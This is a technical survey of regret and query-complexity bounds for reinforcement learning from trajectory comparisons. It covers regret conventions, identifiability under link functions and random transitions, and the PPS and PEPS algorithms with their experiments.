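# Regret and query bounds for reinforcement learning from online trajectory comparisons

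## What is being learned from comparisons, and how is regret counted?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. In the standard version, the environment returns a numerical reward after each action, and the agent looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the agent instead makes two attempts at a task and learns only which one an evaluator, usually a person, preferred. Much of the literature calls this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although that name also covers other kinds of feedback.

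Agents are trained on comparisons instead of rewards because, for many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of driving and robotics, where users have trouble both putting numbers on what they want and demonstrating it. A badly chosen reward can also lead to reward hacking, in which undesirable behaviour earns a high total. It is easier to say which of two attempts went better, but each comparison gives the agent only one noisy bit about whole attempts, with no indication of which action made the difference. Theorists try to work out how many bad attempts the agent makes while learning from so little information, and how many questions it has to ask the evaluator.

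By the early 2010s, researchers were training robots from human preferences, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues used comparisons to train neural networks on Atari games and simulated robots. Theorists had been studying a one-step version of the problem since 2009. Novoseller and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2019 and proved the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning. The guarantee was asymptotic, so it described the long run but gave no bound for any particular number of episodes.

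### The task and the protocol

The environment is an episodic Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions, and episodes of H steps. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action, and moves to a next state drawn at random from a distribution that depends only on the current state and action. In most of the results, the agent does not know these transition probabilities at the start.

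When a robot learns to hand a cup to a person, for example, the state is the position of the robot's arm and the person's hand, an action is a small motor command, and an episode is one handover. A trajectory τ = (s₁, a₁, …, s_H, a_H) is the full record of states and actions in an episode. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Because the transitions are random, the same policy can produce a smooth handover in one episode and a clumsy one in the next.

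Learning goes on for T episodes. In episode t:

1. The agent picks two policies, πₜ and πₜ′, on the basis of everything it has seen so far.
2. It runs each of them once from the starting state, which gives two trajectories, τₜ and τₜ′.
3. The evaluator compares the trajectories and returns one bit, oₜ, equal to 1 for τₜ and 0 for τₜ′.

Each learning episode contains two runs and 2H actions. The agent cannot ask about made-up trajectories. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) explicitly require this in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, because people may be unable to judge inputs unlike anything a real run would produce.

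Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, vary this protocol by letting the agent skip step 3 when it expects to learn little from the answer. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, fix the second policy in advance as a reference against which the evaluator judges every new trajectory. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, depart further by comparing actions at each state the agent visits. They note that neither this kind of feedback nor trajectory comparison directly reduces to the other.

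### Hidden scores and noisy answers

Something has to connect the answers to a goal. Most of the theory assumes that every trajectory has a score r(τ), which the agent never sees, and that the evaluator's answer depends at random on the difference between two scores:

Pr(evaluator prefers τ to τ′) = σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)).

The link function σ increases with the difference in scores and satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, so when two trajectories have equal scores, each is preferred with probability ½. In the Bradley-Terry model, the most common choice, σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Novoseller and colleagues instead use a linear function, σ(x) = ½ + cx, over the range where its value is between 0 and 1. Usually the agent knows σ and has to learn r.

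The answers can be very noisy. If one trajectory scores 0.9 and the other 0.7, the Bradley-Terry probability of an answer in favour of the better one is σ(0.2), or about 55%. A single answer of that kind is barely better than a guess. Note also that only differences enter the formula. Adding 5 to every score leaves every answer probability unchanged, so the agent can learn scores only up to a constant. (That does no harm by itself, since a constant does not change which policy is best, but under some link functions comparisons cannot identify the best policy at all.)

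Papers define a trajectory's score differently. Novoseller and colleagues use a sum of per-step rewards, so the score depends only on how often the trajectory visits each state-action pair. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) uses a score that is linear in known features of the whole trajectory, which need not be sums over steps. For example, a person might mind two jolts during a handover far more than twice as much as one, and a sum of per-step rewards can't represent that unless the state includes a count of jolts. With this more general score, the best policy may have to remember the history of the episode, which makes the set of candidate policies enormous.

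How much an answer is worth depends on the slope of σ. Where the curve is steep, a small change in scores produces a visible change in how often one trajectory wins; where it is flat, quite different scores produce nearly the same answers. The usual summary is

κ = the largest value of 1/σ′(x) over the possible score differences x.

Suppose the agent estimates the probability of a win to within η by repeating a comparison. Inverting σ to recover the score difference can increase the error to κη. For the Bradley-Terry model, 1/σ′(x) = 2 + eˣ + e^(−x), which is 4 for equal scores and about 5.1 for a difference of 1. If differences can be as large as H, its maximum grows exponentially with H. Wang and colleagues state the same condition as a lower bound α on the slope of σ, so their α is 1/κ.

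With a single state and H = 1, the problem reduces to the dueling bandit. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues) defines this as learning from noisy comparisons between pairs of options, called "arms" after the arm of a slot machine, when absolute rewards are not available. In this setting, choosing a policy means choosing an arm, and the evaluator compares the two chosen arms directly. Longer episodes add two difficulties. First, the agent chooses policies but the evaluator judges trajectories, which also depend on the randomness of the environment. Second, as *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out, the evaluator's answer concerns the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the agent cannot test arbitrary combinations of states and actions.

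### Regret over both policies

Write V(π) for the score of a policy, meaning the average of r(τ) over the trajectories it produces, and π⋆ for a policy with the highest score. The regret after T episodes is

Reg(T) = Σₜ ½ [ (V(π⋆) − V(πₜ)) + (V(π⋆) − V(πₜ′)) ].

Suppose the best policy scores 1.0 and the agent runs two policies in an episode, which score 0.9 and 0.7. Their shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.3, so the episode adds the average, 0.2, to the regret. Both policies count because the agent actually runs both, and a failure such as spilling coffee does the same harm even if the agent ran that policy only for comparison.

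An agent that never improves has regret proportional to T. A bound that grows like √T means the average loss per episode falls like 1/√T, so the agent's policies approach the best score. Learning from comparisons adds a conflict that the agent must resolve to achieve this, because it incurs no regret only when it runs a best policy on both sides. In a dueling bandit, that means comparing the best arm with itself, which the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) describes as effectively abstaining from gathering information. In an MDP, two runs of one policy can still differ by chance, but the conflict is similar because regret includes each policy's shortfall, while only the difference between the two trajectories is informative.

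The definition above is the averaged score regret of Pacchiano and colleagues. Other papers define regret differently, so their bounds must be converted before they can be compared. For instance, *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) measures the loss in win probabilities rather than scores. The table applies four conventions to the same episode, using the Bradley-Terry link and assuming for simplicity that each policy always produces the same trajectory.

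| Convention | Loss in one episode | Worked episode | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged score regret | half the sum of the two score shortfalls | 0.20 | Pacchiano and colleagues |
| Unhalved score regret | sum of the two score shortfalls | 0.40 | Novoseller and colleagues; Wu and Sun |
| Preference regret | half the sum of the two winning margins | 0.050 | Pacchiano and colleagues, as an alternative |
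| Sum of winning margins | sum of the two winning margins | 0.099 | Chen and colleagues |

A winning margin here is the probability that π⋆ beats the other policy, minus one half. In the example, the margins are σ(0.1) − ½ ≈ 0.025 and σ(0.3) − ½ ≈ 0.074.

Doubling the averaged regret undoes the halving. The time counts also need converting, because Novoseller and colleagues use T for the number of actions, which makes T/(2H) pairs of trajectories. If T instead counts episodes, each with one pair of trajectories, a bound of C√N on the unhalved regret over N actions becomes C√(2H)·√T. The bound on the averaged regret is half that, or C√(H/2)·√T. With H = 10, √(H/2) is about 2.2. A factor of √H is easy to miss when comparing two rates that are both written as √T.

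Going from scores to winning margins takes an argument. Pacchiano and colleagues define the probability that one policy beats another as σ applied to the difference of the two policies' average scores. For a score gap x, the Bradley-Terry margin is then

σ(x) − ½ = (eˣ − 1) / (2(eˣ + 1)).

When x lies between 0 and 1, the numerator is at least x and the denominator is at most 2(e + 1), so the margin is at least x/(2(e + 1)), or about 0.13x. The numerator is at most 2x and the denominator is at least 4, so the margin is at most x/2. Summing over episodes gives their result that, for bounded scores, preference regret is between about 0.13 and 0.5 times the averaged score regret, so if one grows more slowly than T, the other does too.

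The same reasoning works for any link with a bounded slope. A gap of x gives a margin of at least x/κ, so multiplying a bound on preference regret by κ gives a bound on score regret. The resulting bound is much looser when scores are large, because a margin can never exceed one half. A policy 5 points short of the best and a policy 50 points short therefore have nearly the same preference regret.

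The conversion can fail under Chen and colleagues' definition of the probability that one policy beats another. They average the evaluator's answers over the random trajectories, which is what one would observe by running the comparison many times. Suppose one policy scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while another always scores 0.9. The first has the higher average, 1.0, and applying σ to the difference between the averages makes it the winner with probability 0.52. When the answers are averaged over trajectories instead, it wins only about 36% of the time. The policy that wins most often can therefore differ from the one with the highest average score, and regret against one is a poor guide to regret against the other. The two definitions agree when the link is linear, or when each policy produces the same trajectory every time it is run.

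Chen and colleagues assume only that some policy π⋆ beats every other policy at least half the time. They do not need a hidden score. Wang and colleagues observe that such a π⋆ always exists, even when preferences are cyclic, if it may choose at random among policies. It is then called the von Neumann winner.

Other definitions of regret suit particular uses. *Dueling Bandits With Weak Regret* (2017) counts only the shortfall of the better option, which makes sense if a user sees both and takes the one they like. The worked episode would have a weak regret of 0.1. That paper uses "strong" regret for the average of the two shortfalls, while Busa-Fekete and colleagues use the term for the larger one. Shi and colleagues count only the learner's own policy, not the reference, and measure it by its probability of beating the reference. Novoseller and colleagues bound Bayesian regret, which is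 regret averaged over a prior distribution of environments and rewards. Such a bound is weaker than one that holds for every environment, since an algorithm can do badly in environments that are unlikely under the prior.

From here on, T is the number of episodes, each with two runs, and regret means the averaged score regret Reg(T), except where a result depends on another definition.

### A good final policy, and the price of a question

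Regret counts the agent's losses throughout learning, but other measures evaluate only the final policy, no matter how poor the trajectories were during learning. Xu and colleagues aim to return an ε-optimal policy, meaning one whose score is within ε of the best, with probability at least 1 − δ. Similarly, the simple Bayesian regret in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) is the expected shortfall of the final policy.

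The two goals are related, though not symmetrically. Low regret gives a good policy with almost no extra work. A policy chosen uniformly at random from the 2T that the agent ran has an expected shortfall of exactly Reg(T)/T. If the regret is at most C√T, then C²/ε² episodes are enough to bring that shortfall down to at most ε.

Converting a sample-complexity bound into a regret bound loses more than the reverse conversion. Suppose an algorithm needs C/ε² episodes to find an ε-optimal policy, and each episode may add up to B to the regret. After those episodes, the agent uses the policy it found for both trajectories in every comparison. The total regret is at most about BC/ε² + εT, and the best choice of ε makes this bound grow like T^(2/3). Over a million episodes, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000. Dueling bandits can avoid this faster growth. With finitely many arms, an algorithm may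 identify the best one exactly, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues show that if it errs with probability at most 1/T, committing to its choice adds only a constant to the expected regret.

Finding an ε-optimal policy uses two resources, which Wang and colleagues call sample complexity and query complexity, now the usual terms. Sample complexity is the amount of interaction with the environment, counted here in episodes. Query complexity is the number of comparisons the evaluator makes. In the basic protocol the agent asks for one comparison per episode, so the two are equal. They can differ if the agent may run trajectories without asking about them. Wu and Sun set Zₜ to 1 if the agent asks in episode t and 0 otherwise, and bound the sum of the Zₜ as well as the regret.

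Xu and colleagues count environment steps and comparisons separately because people are usually slower and more expensive than machines. Wu and Sun illustrate the difference in scale with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. It used about 30,000 instances of feedback, while the underlying GPT-3 model was trained on an internet-scale text collection. Wang and colleagues note that if every trajectory needs human feedback, training stops at each one until somebody responds.

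If trajectories come from a fast simulator, a bad one does almost no harm, so the aim is to minimize the number of questions. Novoseller and colleagues instead had in mind adaptive experiments and robots working with people whose movements are hard to model, where each trial takes place in the real world and is as burdensome as the question about it. A person working with such a robot has to sit through every clumsy handover, including those the robot tried only to learn from, and regret is the measure that counts them.

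## When do comparisons of trajectories identify the best policy?

An agent can keep its regret growing more slowly than T only if it can eventually learn from the evaluator's answers which policy scores highest. To set aside the speed of learning, suppose the agent already knows every transition probability and, for every pair of trajectories, exactly how often the evaluator would prefer the first. If two reward functions fit this information equally well but have different best policies, asking more questions will not help. Statisticians then say the data do not identify the best policy.

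### Harmless ambiguity

Besides the harmless constant in the scores, comparisons leave the rewards of single steps uncertain. Suppose a robot that hands over cups gets a bonus of 1 for picking up the cup and a penalty of 1 for letting go of it, or for still holding it when the episode ends. This changes the rewards of some steps but not the total for any trajectory, so every answer stays the same. Theorists call this potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that logistic answers about whole trajectories determine the reward function except for such changes, constant shifts, and the rewards of transitions that the agent can never reach. None of these affects which policy is best in that environment.

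The ambiguity does rule out the usual way of learning values. Most reward-based algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a in state s, through the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average value of the next state.

Algorithms that estimate Q from rewards observe r(s, a) after each action and use it to correct the estimate. An agent that sees only comparisons doesn't observe r(s, a). Xu and colleagues point out that it cannot form an unbiased estimate of Q, because adding a constant to the rewards changes Q but not the preferences. If every reward increases by c and h steps remain, every Q-value at that point increases by ch. The ranking of the actions stays the same, so the agent may still be able to learn which action is better.

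Comparisons of trajectories may not identify the best policy when episodes vary in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) considers tasks that end on success or failure, with an evaluator who compares segments of equal length. If each step has a reward of -1, the best policy may be to end the episode quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes each reward 1, so the best policy is to keep the episode going. The comparisons don't change, because both segments gain the same total reward. This problem does not arise when every episode has exactly H steps.

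### Perfect answers and random transitions

When transitions are random, finding the best policy can be impossible if the evaluator always picks the trajectory with the higher score. Xu and colleagues give the example of a policy that earns 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, compared with a policy that always earns 0.01. The first policy's average score is 0.1, ten times the second's, but it loses nine comparisons out of ten.

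The paper extends the example to three policies that form a cycle, each beating the next. The environment has two steps, and the policies differ only in their first action.

| Policy | Possible scores | Average score | Result against the next policy in the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.01 | 0.208 | loses to π₁ 80% of the time |
| π₁ | always 0.02 | 0.02 | loses to π₂ 60% of the time |
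| π₂ | 0.5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.30 | loses to π₀ 52% of the time |

In the last row, π₂ wins only when it scores 0.5 and π₀ scores 0.01, which has probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The evaluator ranks trajectories consistently, and the cycle among policies arises only because the trajectories being compared are sampled at random. No policy here beats both of the others, though a von Neumann winner, which may be a random mixture of policies, still exists.

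The policy with the highest average is still well defined, and in the table it is π₂. But Wang and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to work out the averages from the answers when the slope of the link function has no positive lower bound. A perfect evaluator is one example, because its link jumps from 0 to 1.

Their instance fits the handover robot. A fast handover is smooth half the time and spills the coffee the other half. A slow handover always succeeds, a little awkwardly. The evaluator always prefers smooth to slow, slow to spilled, and smooth to spilled. Two sets of scores fit these answers:

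- smooth 0.5, slow 0, spilled −1, so the fast handover averages −0.25 and the slow one is better;
- smooth 1, slow 0, spilled −0.5, so the fast handover averages 0.25 and is the better one.

The answers give only the order of the outcomes, but the best choice depends on whether a smooth handover is worth the risk of a spill. The agent sees the same data under both sets of scores, so it picks the fast handover in the same expected fraction p of its T runs. Its regret is 0.25pT under the first set and 0.25(1 − p)T under the second. The larger of these is at least 0.125T, so worst-case regret grows in proportion to T.

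A noisy evaluator can be more useful than a perfect one. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, answers with logistic noise leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, because we can infer how far apart two scores are from how often the evaluator makes mistakes.

The loss from noiseless answers can be large. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) study a language model that chooses among m fixed strategies for answering queries and cannot always pick the ideal one. The unpredictable query corresponds to the random transition. They show that for any such model and any training algorithm, some utility function makes the trained model worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least like √m, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. Adding a number of numerical ratings proportional to log² m is enough to keep this factor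 below a constant.

Another solution is to change what the evaluator judges. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes a model in which people prefer the segment whose actions gave up less expected reward, regardless of what happened afterwards. Under this model, even noiseless answers identify the best policies. An evaluator who thinks the fast handover is worth the risk would prefer it to the slow one even after a spill. But the evaluator must already be able to recognize good decisions, which is demanding in tasks where the agent is supposed to find them.

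### An unknown link function

Wang and colleagues also show that an agent may be unable to find the best policy when the evaluator's answers are noisy in an unknown way, even if the agent knows that the link is one of two candidates.

Suppose the evaluator prefers smooth to slow 70% of the time, slow to spilled 80%, and smooth to spilled 90.3%. With the logistic link, the scores 0.847, 0 and −1.386 reproduce these rates. The other candidate is a bent line, equal to ½ + x up to a difference of 0.3 and rising with slope 0.516 after that. Under this link, the scores 0.2, 0 and −0.3 give the same three rates. Now let the fast handover be smooth with probability 0.61 and spill with probability 0.39. Its average is about −0.024 under the logistic scores and 0.005 under the others, so the slow handover is best in one case and the fast one in the other. (The published proof has 0.61 and 0.39 the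 wrong way round, which makes the slow option best under both.)

The stakes are tiny here because the two links are so similar, but they grow if the second link has a more irregular shape. For example, the logistic link turns rates of 60%, 90% and 93.1% into scores of 0.405, 0 and −2.197. A link that rises slowly to 0.6 at a difference of 0.9, sharply to 0.9 at a difference of 1, and then slowly to 0.931 at a difference of 1.9 fits the same rates with scores of 0.9, 0 and −1. If the fast handover is smooth 70% of the time, its average score is about −0.38 under the logistic link and 0.33 under the other.

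Both instances depend on having only a few outcomes. If the scores filled an interval, the agent could look for pairs of trajectories with equal winning rates. Such pairs have equal score differences under any increasing link, and enough of them would determine the scores up to a shift and a scale factor, which is enough to rank policies. In practice, the agent would need very precise winning rates for a great many pairs.

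Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid needing to know the link by having an evaluator compare two batches of D trajectories by average score. Chance mostly cancels out in a large batch, so the majority answer is the policy with the higher average, whatever the link. They prove that the smallest difference between policies that such an evaluator can reliably detect shrinks at least as fast as H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. For scores up to H = 10 and a difference of 0.1, that guarantee requires batches of around 10,000 trajectories, and they acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately. The algorithm also converges only to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no improvement, and this may not be the best policy.

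Assuming the wrong link lowered returns in the Sign-SZPO experiments on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. When the simulated evaluator switched from a logistic to a linear link, the final return of a method that assumed the logistic link fell from about 1,734 to 1,346, while Sign-SZPO's fell from 1,589 to 1,542. Each batch held a single trajectory, which was enough because the transitions are nearly deterministic. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) also does not assume a known link, and proves convergence for language-model training if the class of candidate policies contains the right one.

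### Winning most often and scoring highest

Suppose now that the link is logistic and the agent knows it. Policy A scores 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, and policy B always scores 1. A has the higher average, 2 against 1, but its chance of winning a comparison is

0.2 × σ(9) + 0.8 × σ(−1) ≈ 0.2 × 0.9999 + 0.8 × 0.269 ≈ 0.415.

A gains far more from its rare successes than it loses from its failures, but a comparison can't reflect this because winning margins are capped at one half. An algorithm that treats A and B as the arms of a dueling bandit and keeps whichever wins more often will settle on B and add 1 to its regret in every episode from then on.

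The same insensitivity can make a dangerous policy look good. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares an action that always earns 0 with one that earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second action averages −1.1 but wins 90% of noiseless comparisons, so a training method that rewards wins shifts towards it. With logistic noise, it would still win about 66% of comparisons.

Pacchiano and colleagues avoid the conflict by applying the link function to average scores, so A wins with probability σ(1), about 73%. Their preference regret therefore does not measure how often sampled trajectories win.

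The policy with the highest average score also wins most often if the link is linear, or if transitions and policies are deterministic, so that each policy produces a single trajectory. For example, with a linear link of slope 0.05, A would beat B with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.55. This equals ½ + 0.05 × (2 − 1), where 2 − 1 is the difference between their average scores.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

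Most of the theory assumes a known link whose slope is at least 1/κ over all possible score differences. The agent can then invert the link for each pair of trajectories and average the resulting score differences. In the example above, it would find that A's outcomes differ from B's by 9 and −1, so A is better by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. It can therefore choose A even though A usually loses. Large differences are estimated less precisely because the logistic link is nearly flat there, with 1/σ′ ≈ 8,100 at a difference of 9, compared with 4 for equal scores.

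The assumption is strong because it requires a person's inconsistency to measure the strength of their preference, in a way the agent knows beforehand. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise carries this much information in practice and note that Bradley-Terry noise models are mostly unverifiable. Data can refute the logistic link, since it requires the odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. But the rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3% meet this requirement and also fit the bent line.

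Whether comparisons identify the best policy also depends on whether the link acts on score differences. Zhao and colleagues consider an evaluator who prefers a response of utility u to one of utility v with probability u/(u + v). Doubling all the utilities for one query changes none of these probabilities. Since the evaluator compares only responses to the same query, the agent cannot tell which queries matter most, and the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to m.

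A linear link is a stronger assumption, but it lets the agent rank policies directly by their winning rates. The line must cover the full range of score differences without reaching 0 or 1 early, so if differences can be as large as 10, the slope is at most 0.05 and κ is at least 20. Winning margins, measured as the winning probability minus 1/2, must also add up, a condition that *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) states for comparisons of single steps. In the first unknown-link example, smooth beats slow by a margin of 0.2 and slow beats spilled by 0.3, so under a linear link smooth would have to beat spilled every time. It actually wins 90.3% of the time, so the link in that example can't be linear.

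Xu and colleagues place their condition on policies instead. Their Assumption 1 requires a constant C₀ > 0 such that, whenever policy π has a higher value than π′ from a state s,

Pr(a trajectory of π from s beats one of π′) − ½ ≥ C₀ × (value of π from s − value of π′ from s).

The highest-scoring policy then beats every policy with a lower score, which rules out preference cycles. The inequality also implies that if π beats π′ by a margin of at most η, its value is higher by at most η/C₀. Individual answers can follow any pattern that satisfies the inequality, so the agent doesn't need to know a link function. A linear link function satisfies the condition, with C₀ equal to its slope. Deterministic transitions also satisfy it if the evaluator picks the better trajectory with some fixed probability above one half.

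With random transitions, a logistic link between trajectories can violate the condition, as A and B show. Xu and colleagues say that the condition holds for Bradley-Terry preferences, but that is true only if the model describes preferences between policies. How much this matters depends on the scale of the scores. Between 0 and 1 the logistic curve is almost straight, and a policy that scores 1 with probability 0.105 and otherwise 0 wins 49.98% of its comparisons with a policy that always scores 0.1. The comparisons still favor the worse policy, but choosing it lowers the expected score by only 0.005 per run.

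## Can the agent learn by comparing actions one state at a time?

If the policy with the higher value always wins more comparisons, as Assumption 1 requires, the agent can look for the best action in a state without estimating any rewards. It tries two actions there, follows the same policy after each, and asks which attempt went better. Xu and colleagues built two algorithms on this idea and proved the first bounds for preference-based reinforcement learning that hold after a finite number of episodes. The bounds concern finding an ε-optimal policy, not regret. The evaluator sees what happened after each action, whereas in the protocol of Tsuchiya and colleagues it judges the actions directly.

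### Working backwards with a simulator

The simpler algorithm, Preference-based Policy Search (PPS), needs a simulator that the agent can start in any state. For the handover robot, this means placing the arm, the cup and the person's hand in any position and running from there. The agent works from the last step to the first:

1. In each state that can occur at step H, it treats the A actions as arms of a dueling bandit. It compares pairs of actions until the bandit algorithm returns one that loses to no other by more than a small margin η, and it stores that action.
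2. It goes back to step H − 1. To compare actions a and a′ in state s, it starts the simulator in s twice, takes a in one run and a′ in the other, and finishes both runs with the actions it stored for step H.
3. It repeats this for every earlier step, always finishing the runs with the policy it has already learned.

The evaluator compares only the parts of the trajectories from s onwards. The agent's later policy stays the same while it compares actions in s, so for each pair of actions, one beats the other with a fixed probability, as the bandit algorithm requires. If the agent worked forwards, this probability would shift whenever the agent changed its later actions.

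Under Assumption 1, a margin of at most η means a loss in value of at most η/C₀. The agent sets η = C₀ε/H, so each stored action is within ε/H of the best action in that state, given the later policy.

To see why this is accurate enough, write π̂ for the learned policy, and let Gₕ be the policy that follows π⋆ for the first h steps and π̂ for the rest. Then G₀ is π̂ and G_H is π⋆, so

V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = Σₕ [V(Gₕ) − V(Gₕ₋₁)], summed over h = 1, …, H.

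Gₕ and Gₕ₋₁ both follow π⋆ before step h and π̂ after it, and differ only in the action at step h. Each term is therefore the value lost by taking π̂'s action instead of π⋆'s at step h and then following π̂, averaged over the states that π⋆ reaches at step h. The evaluator compared these same continuations, so each term is at most ε/H, and the H terms add up to at most ε. This decomposition is called the performance difference lemma.

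With a good bandit algorithm, each state takes about A/η² comparisons. Multiplying by S states gives H²SA/ε² comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. Each comparison uses at most 2H simulator steps, so the total is about H³SA/ε² steps. The number of comparisons is within a factor of about H² of the known lower bound.

These formulas treat C₀ as a constant, but the number of comparisons scales as 1/C₀². With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and C₀ = ¼, the margin η is 0.0025. The agent must then distinguish a 50% winning rate from a 50.25% one, which takes on the order of 160,000 comparisons per action in every state.

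Two conventions also make the bounds look smaller than they would in other papers. Xu and colleagues scale the total reward to at most 1. If it can be as large as H, reaching the same absolute ε takes about H⁴SA/ε² comparisons. They also count a state separately for each step at which it can occur, so 100 positions that can each occur at any of 10 steps give S = 1,000. For this reason, a NeurIPS reviewer of their paper asked whether comparing the bounds with reward-based ones was fair.

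### What the bandit algorithm assumes

The count of A/η² comparisons per state comes from OPT-Maximize, an algorithm from *Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions* (Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, 2017). It finds a strong arm in a small random sample, discards the arms that are not clearly better than it, and runs a knockout tournament among the remaining arms. It requires preferences to satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a beats b and b beats c, then a beats c by at least the larger of the two margins.

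*Beat the Mean Bandit* (Yue and Joachims, 2011) gives an example in which users who prefer A to B 55% of the time and B to C 60% of the time must prefer A to C at least 60% of the time. The paper also shows that real preferences can break this rule. In data on six ranking functions for a search engine, A beat B 55% of the time and B beat D 56%, but A beat D only 54%.

When strong transitivity fails, the actions still have a ranking under Assumption 1, and the agent can compare every pair. Falahatgar and colleagues show that this takes about A²/η² comparisons, again up to a logarithmic factor. With ten actions, that is roughly ten times as many as when strong transitivity holds.

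Some bandit algorithms also need the stochastic triangle inequality, under which a's margin over c is at most a's margin over b plus b's margin over c. Yue and Joachims describe this as diminishing returns. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) relied on both conditions to find a near-best arm with a number of comparisons proportional to the number of arms, and OPT-Maximize achieves the same rate without the triangle inequality. A linear link between trajectories satisfies both conditions, even when transitions are random.

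### Reaching a state without a simulator

A real robot can't start with the cup halfway to the person's hand. It has to learn how to get there from the starting position. The second algorithm, Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS), treats reaching a state as an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. For each state s, the agent sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 otherwise, and uses EULER, an existing algorithm for learning from rewards, to learn to collect it.

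When the agent reaches state s, it takes one of the two actions being compared and then follows the policy it has learned for later steps. The next time it reaches s, it does the same with the other action, then asks the evaluator to compare the two partial trajectories from s. Episodes that don't reach s take time but don't use any queries.

Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy reaches s. An episode can include at most one visit to s, so EULER's regret on the artificial reward is the expected number of visits to s under the best policy for reaching it, minus the expected number under EULER. EULER's regret bound implies that, after enough episodes, the agent makes at least half as many visits as that policy would.

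No algorithm can learn much about a state it almost never reaches, so Xu and colleagues ignore states with μ(s) below ε/(2S). Total reward is at most 1, so a wrong action in one of these states loses at most 1, and π⋆ reaches each of them with probability less than ε/(2S). Together, these states add less than ε/2 to the sum in the performance difference lemma, which leaves ε/2 for errors in the other states.

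For those other states, the agent can require the same accuracy in each, but a state that it reaches only once in 2S/ε episodes then needs about SH²A/ε³ episodes to supply enough comparisons. Alternatively, the agent can spend the same number of episodes on each state and accept less accuracy in states it reaches less often. The error in s then scales as 1/√μ(s), but π⋆ reaches s with probability at most μ(s), so s adds at most an amount proportional to √μ(s) to the final loss. The sum over these states is below ε/2.

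With equal episodes, the bandit algorithm must be able to stop at any time. Xu and colleagues use Yue and Joachims's Beat-the-Mean algorithm. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that it repeatedly compares the arm with the fewest comparisons to a random arm, and drops the arm with the lowest winning rate once that rate is clearly below the highest. It needs the triangle inequality but tolerates some failure of strong transitivity. For the search-engine data, the guarantee requires about 11 times as many comparisons.

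The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors. All three also require Assumption 1.

| Algorithm | Environment steps | Comparisons | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPS, with a simulator | H³SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² | strong transitivity |
| PEPS, equal accuracy | H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε | H²SA/ε² | strong transitivity |
| PEPS, equal episodes | H²S²A/ε² + H³S⁴A/ε | HS²A/ε² | strong transitivity and triangle inequality |

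Xu and colleagues compare the leading terms, where equal episodes reduce steps by a factor of H/ε and increase comparisons by a factor of S/H. But the second term in the step bounds, which covers learning to reach every state, can be much larger than the first. With S = 20, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 200 million per action, while the first is 50 million with equal accuracy and 1 million with equal episodes. Switching to equal episodes lowers the total by only about a fifth but raises comparisons from 50,000 to 200,000 per action. When people make the comparisons, equal accuracy looks like the better choice at this scale.

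A third variant, PEPS2, first learns to reach each state and estimates how often it can do so. It can then set a suitable accuracy for each state in advance and use any bandit algorithm, including OPT-Maximize. The estimates take about S²/ε² additional episodes per state.

### Experiments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two small environments with simulated answers. In the first, the agent crosses a 4×4 grid by moving right or down, and three random squares each hold a reward of 1/3. The second is a set of random MDPs with five steps and four states per step. The baselines were the posterior-sampling method of Novoseller and colleagues and EPMC, an earlier method that uses preferences to estimate a Q-function. Each method had between two and eight episodes per non-terminal state, and each experiment ran 32 times. The probability of each answer was a logistic function of the score difference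 divided by c, where c was either 0.001, which makes the evaluator almost perfect, or 1.

PEPS found better policies than both baselines in both environments. On the grid with c = 0.001, it almost always found the best policy, and in the random MDPs it beat the baselines by more than two standard deviations. Xu and colleagues suggest that the baselines explored almost at random because they need good Q-estimates to explore well, whereas PEPS forces the agent to try actions in every state it can easily reach. With a linear link of slope 0.01, which makes the answers extremely noisy, PEPS did no better than the baselines on the grid but still outperformed them in the random MDPs.

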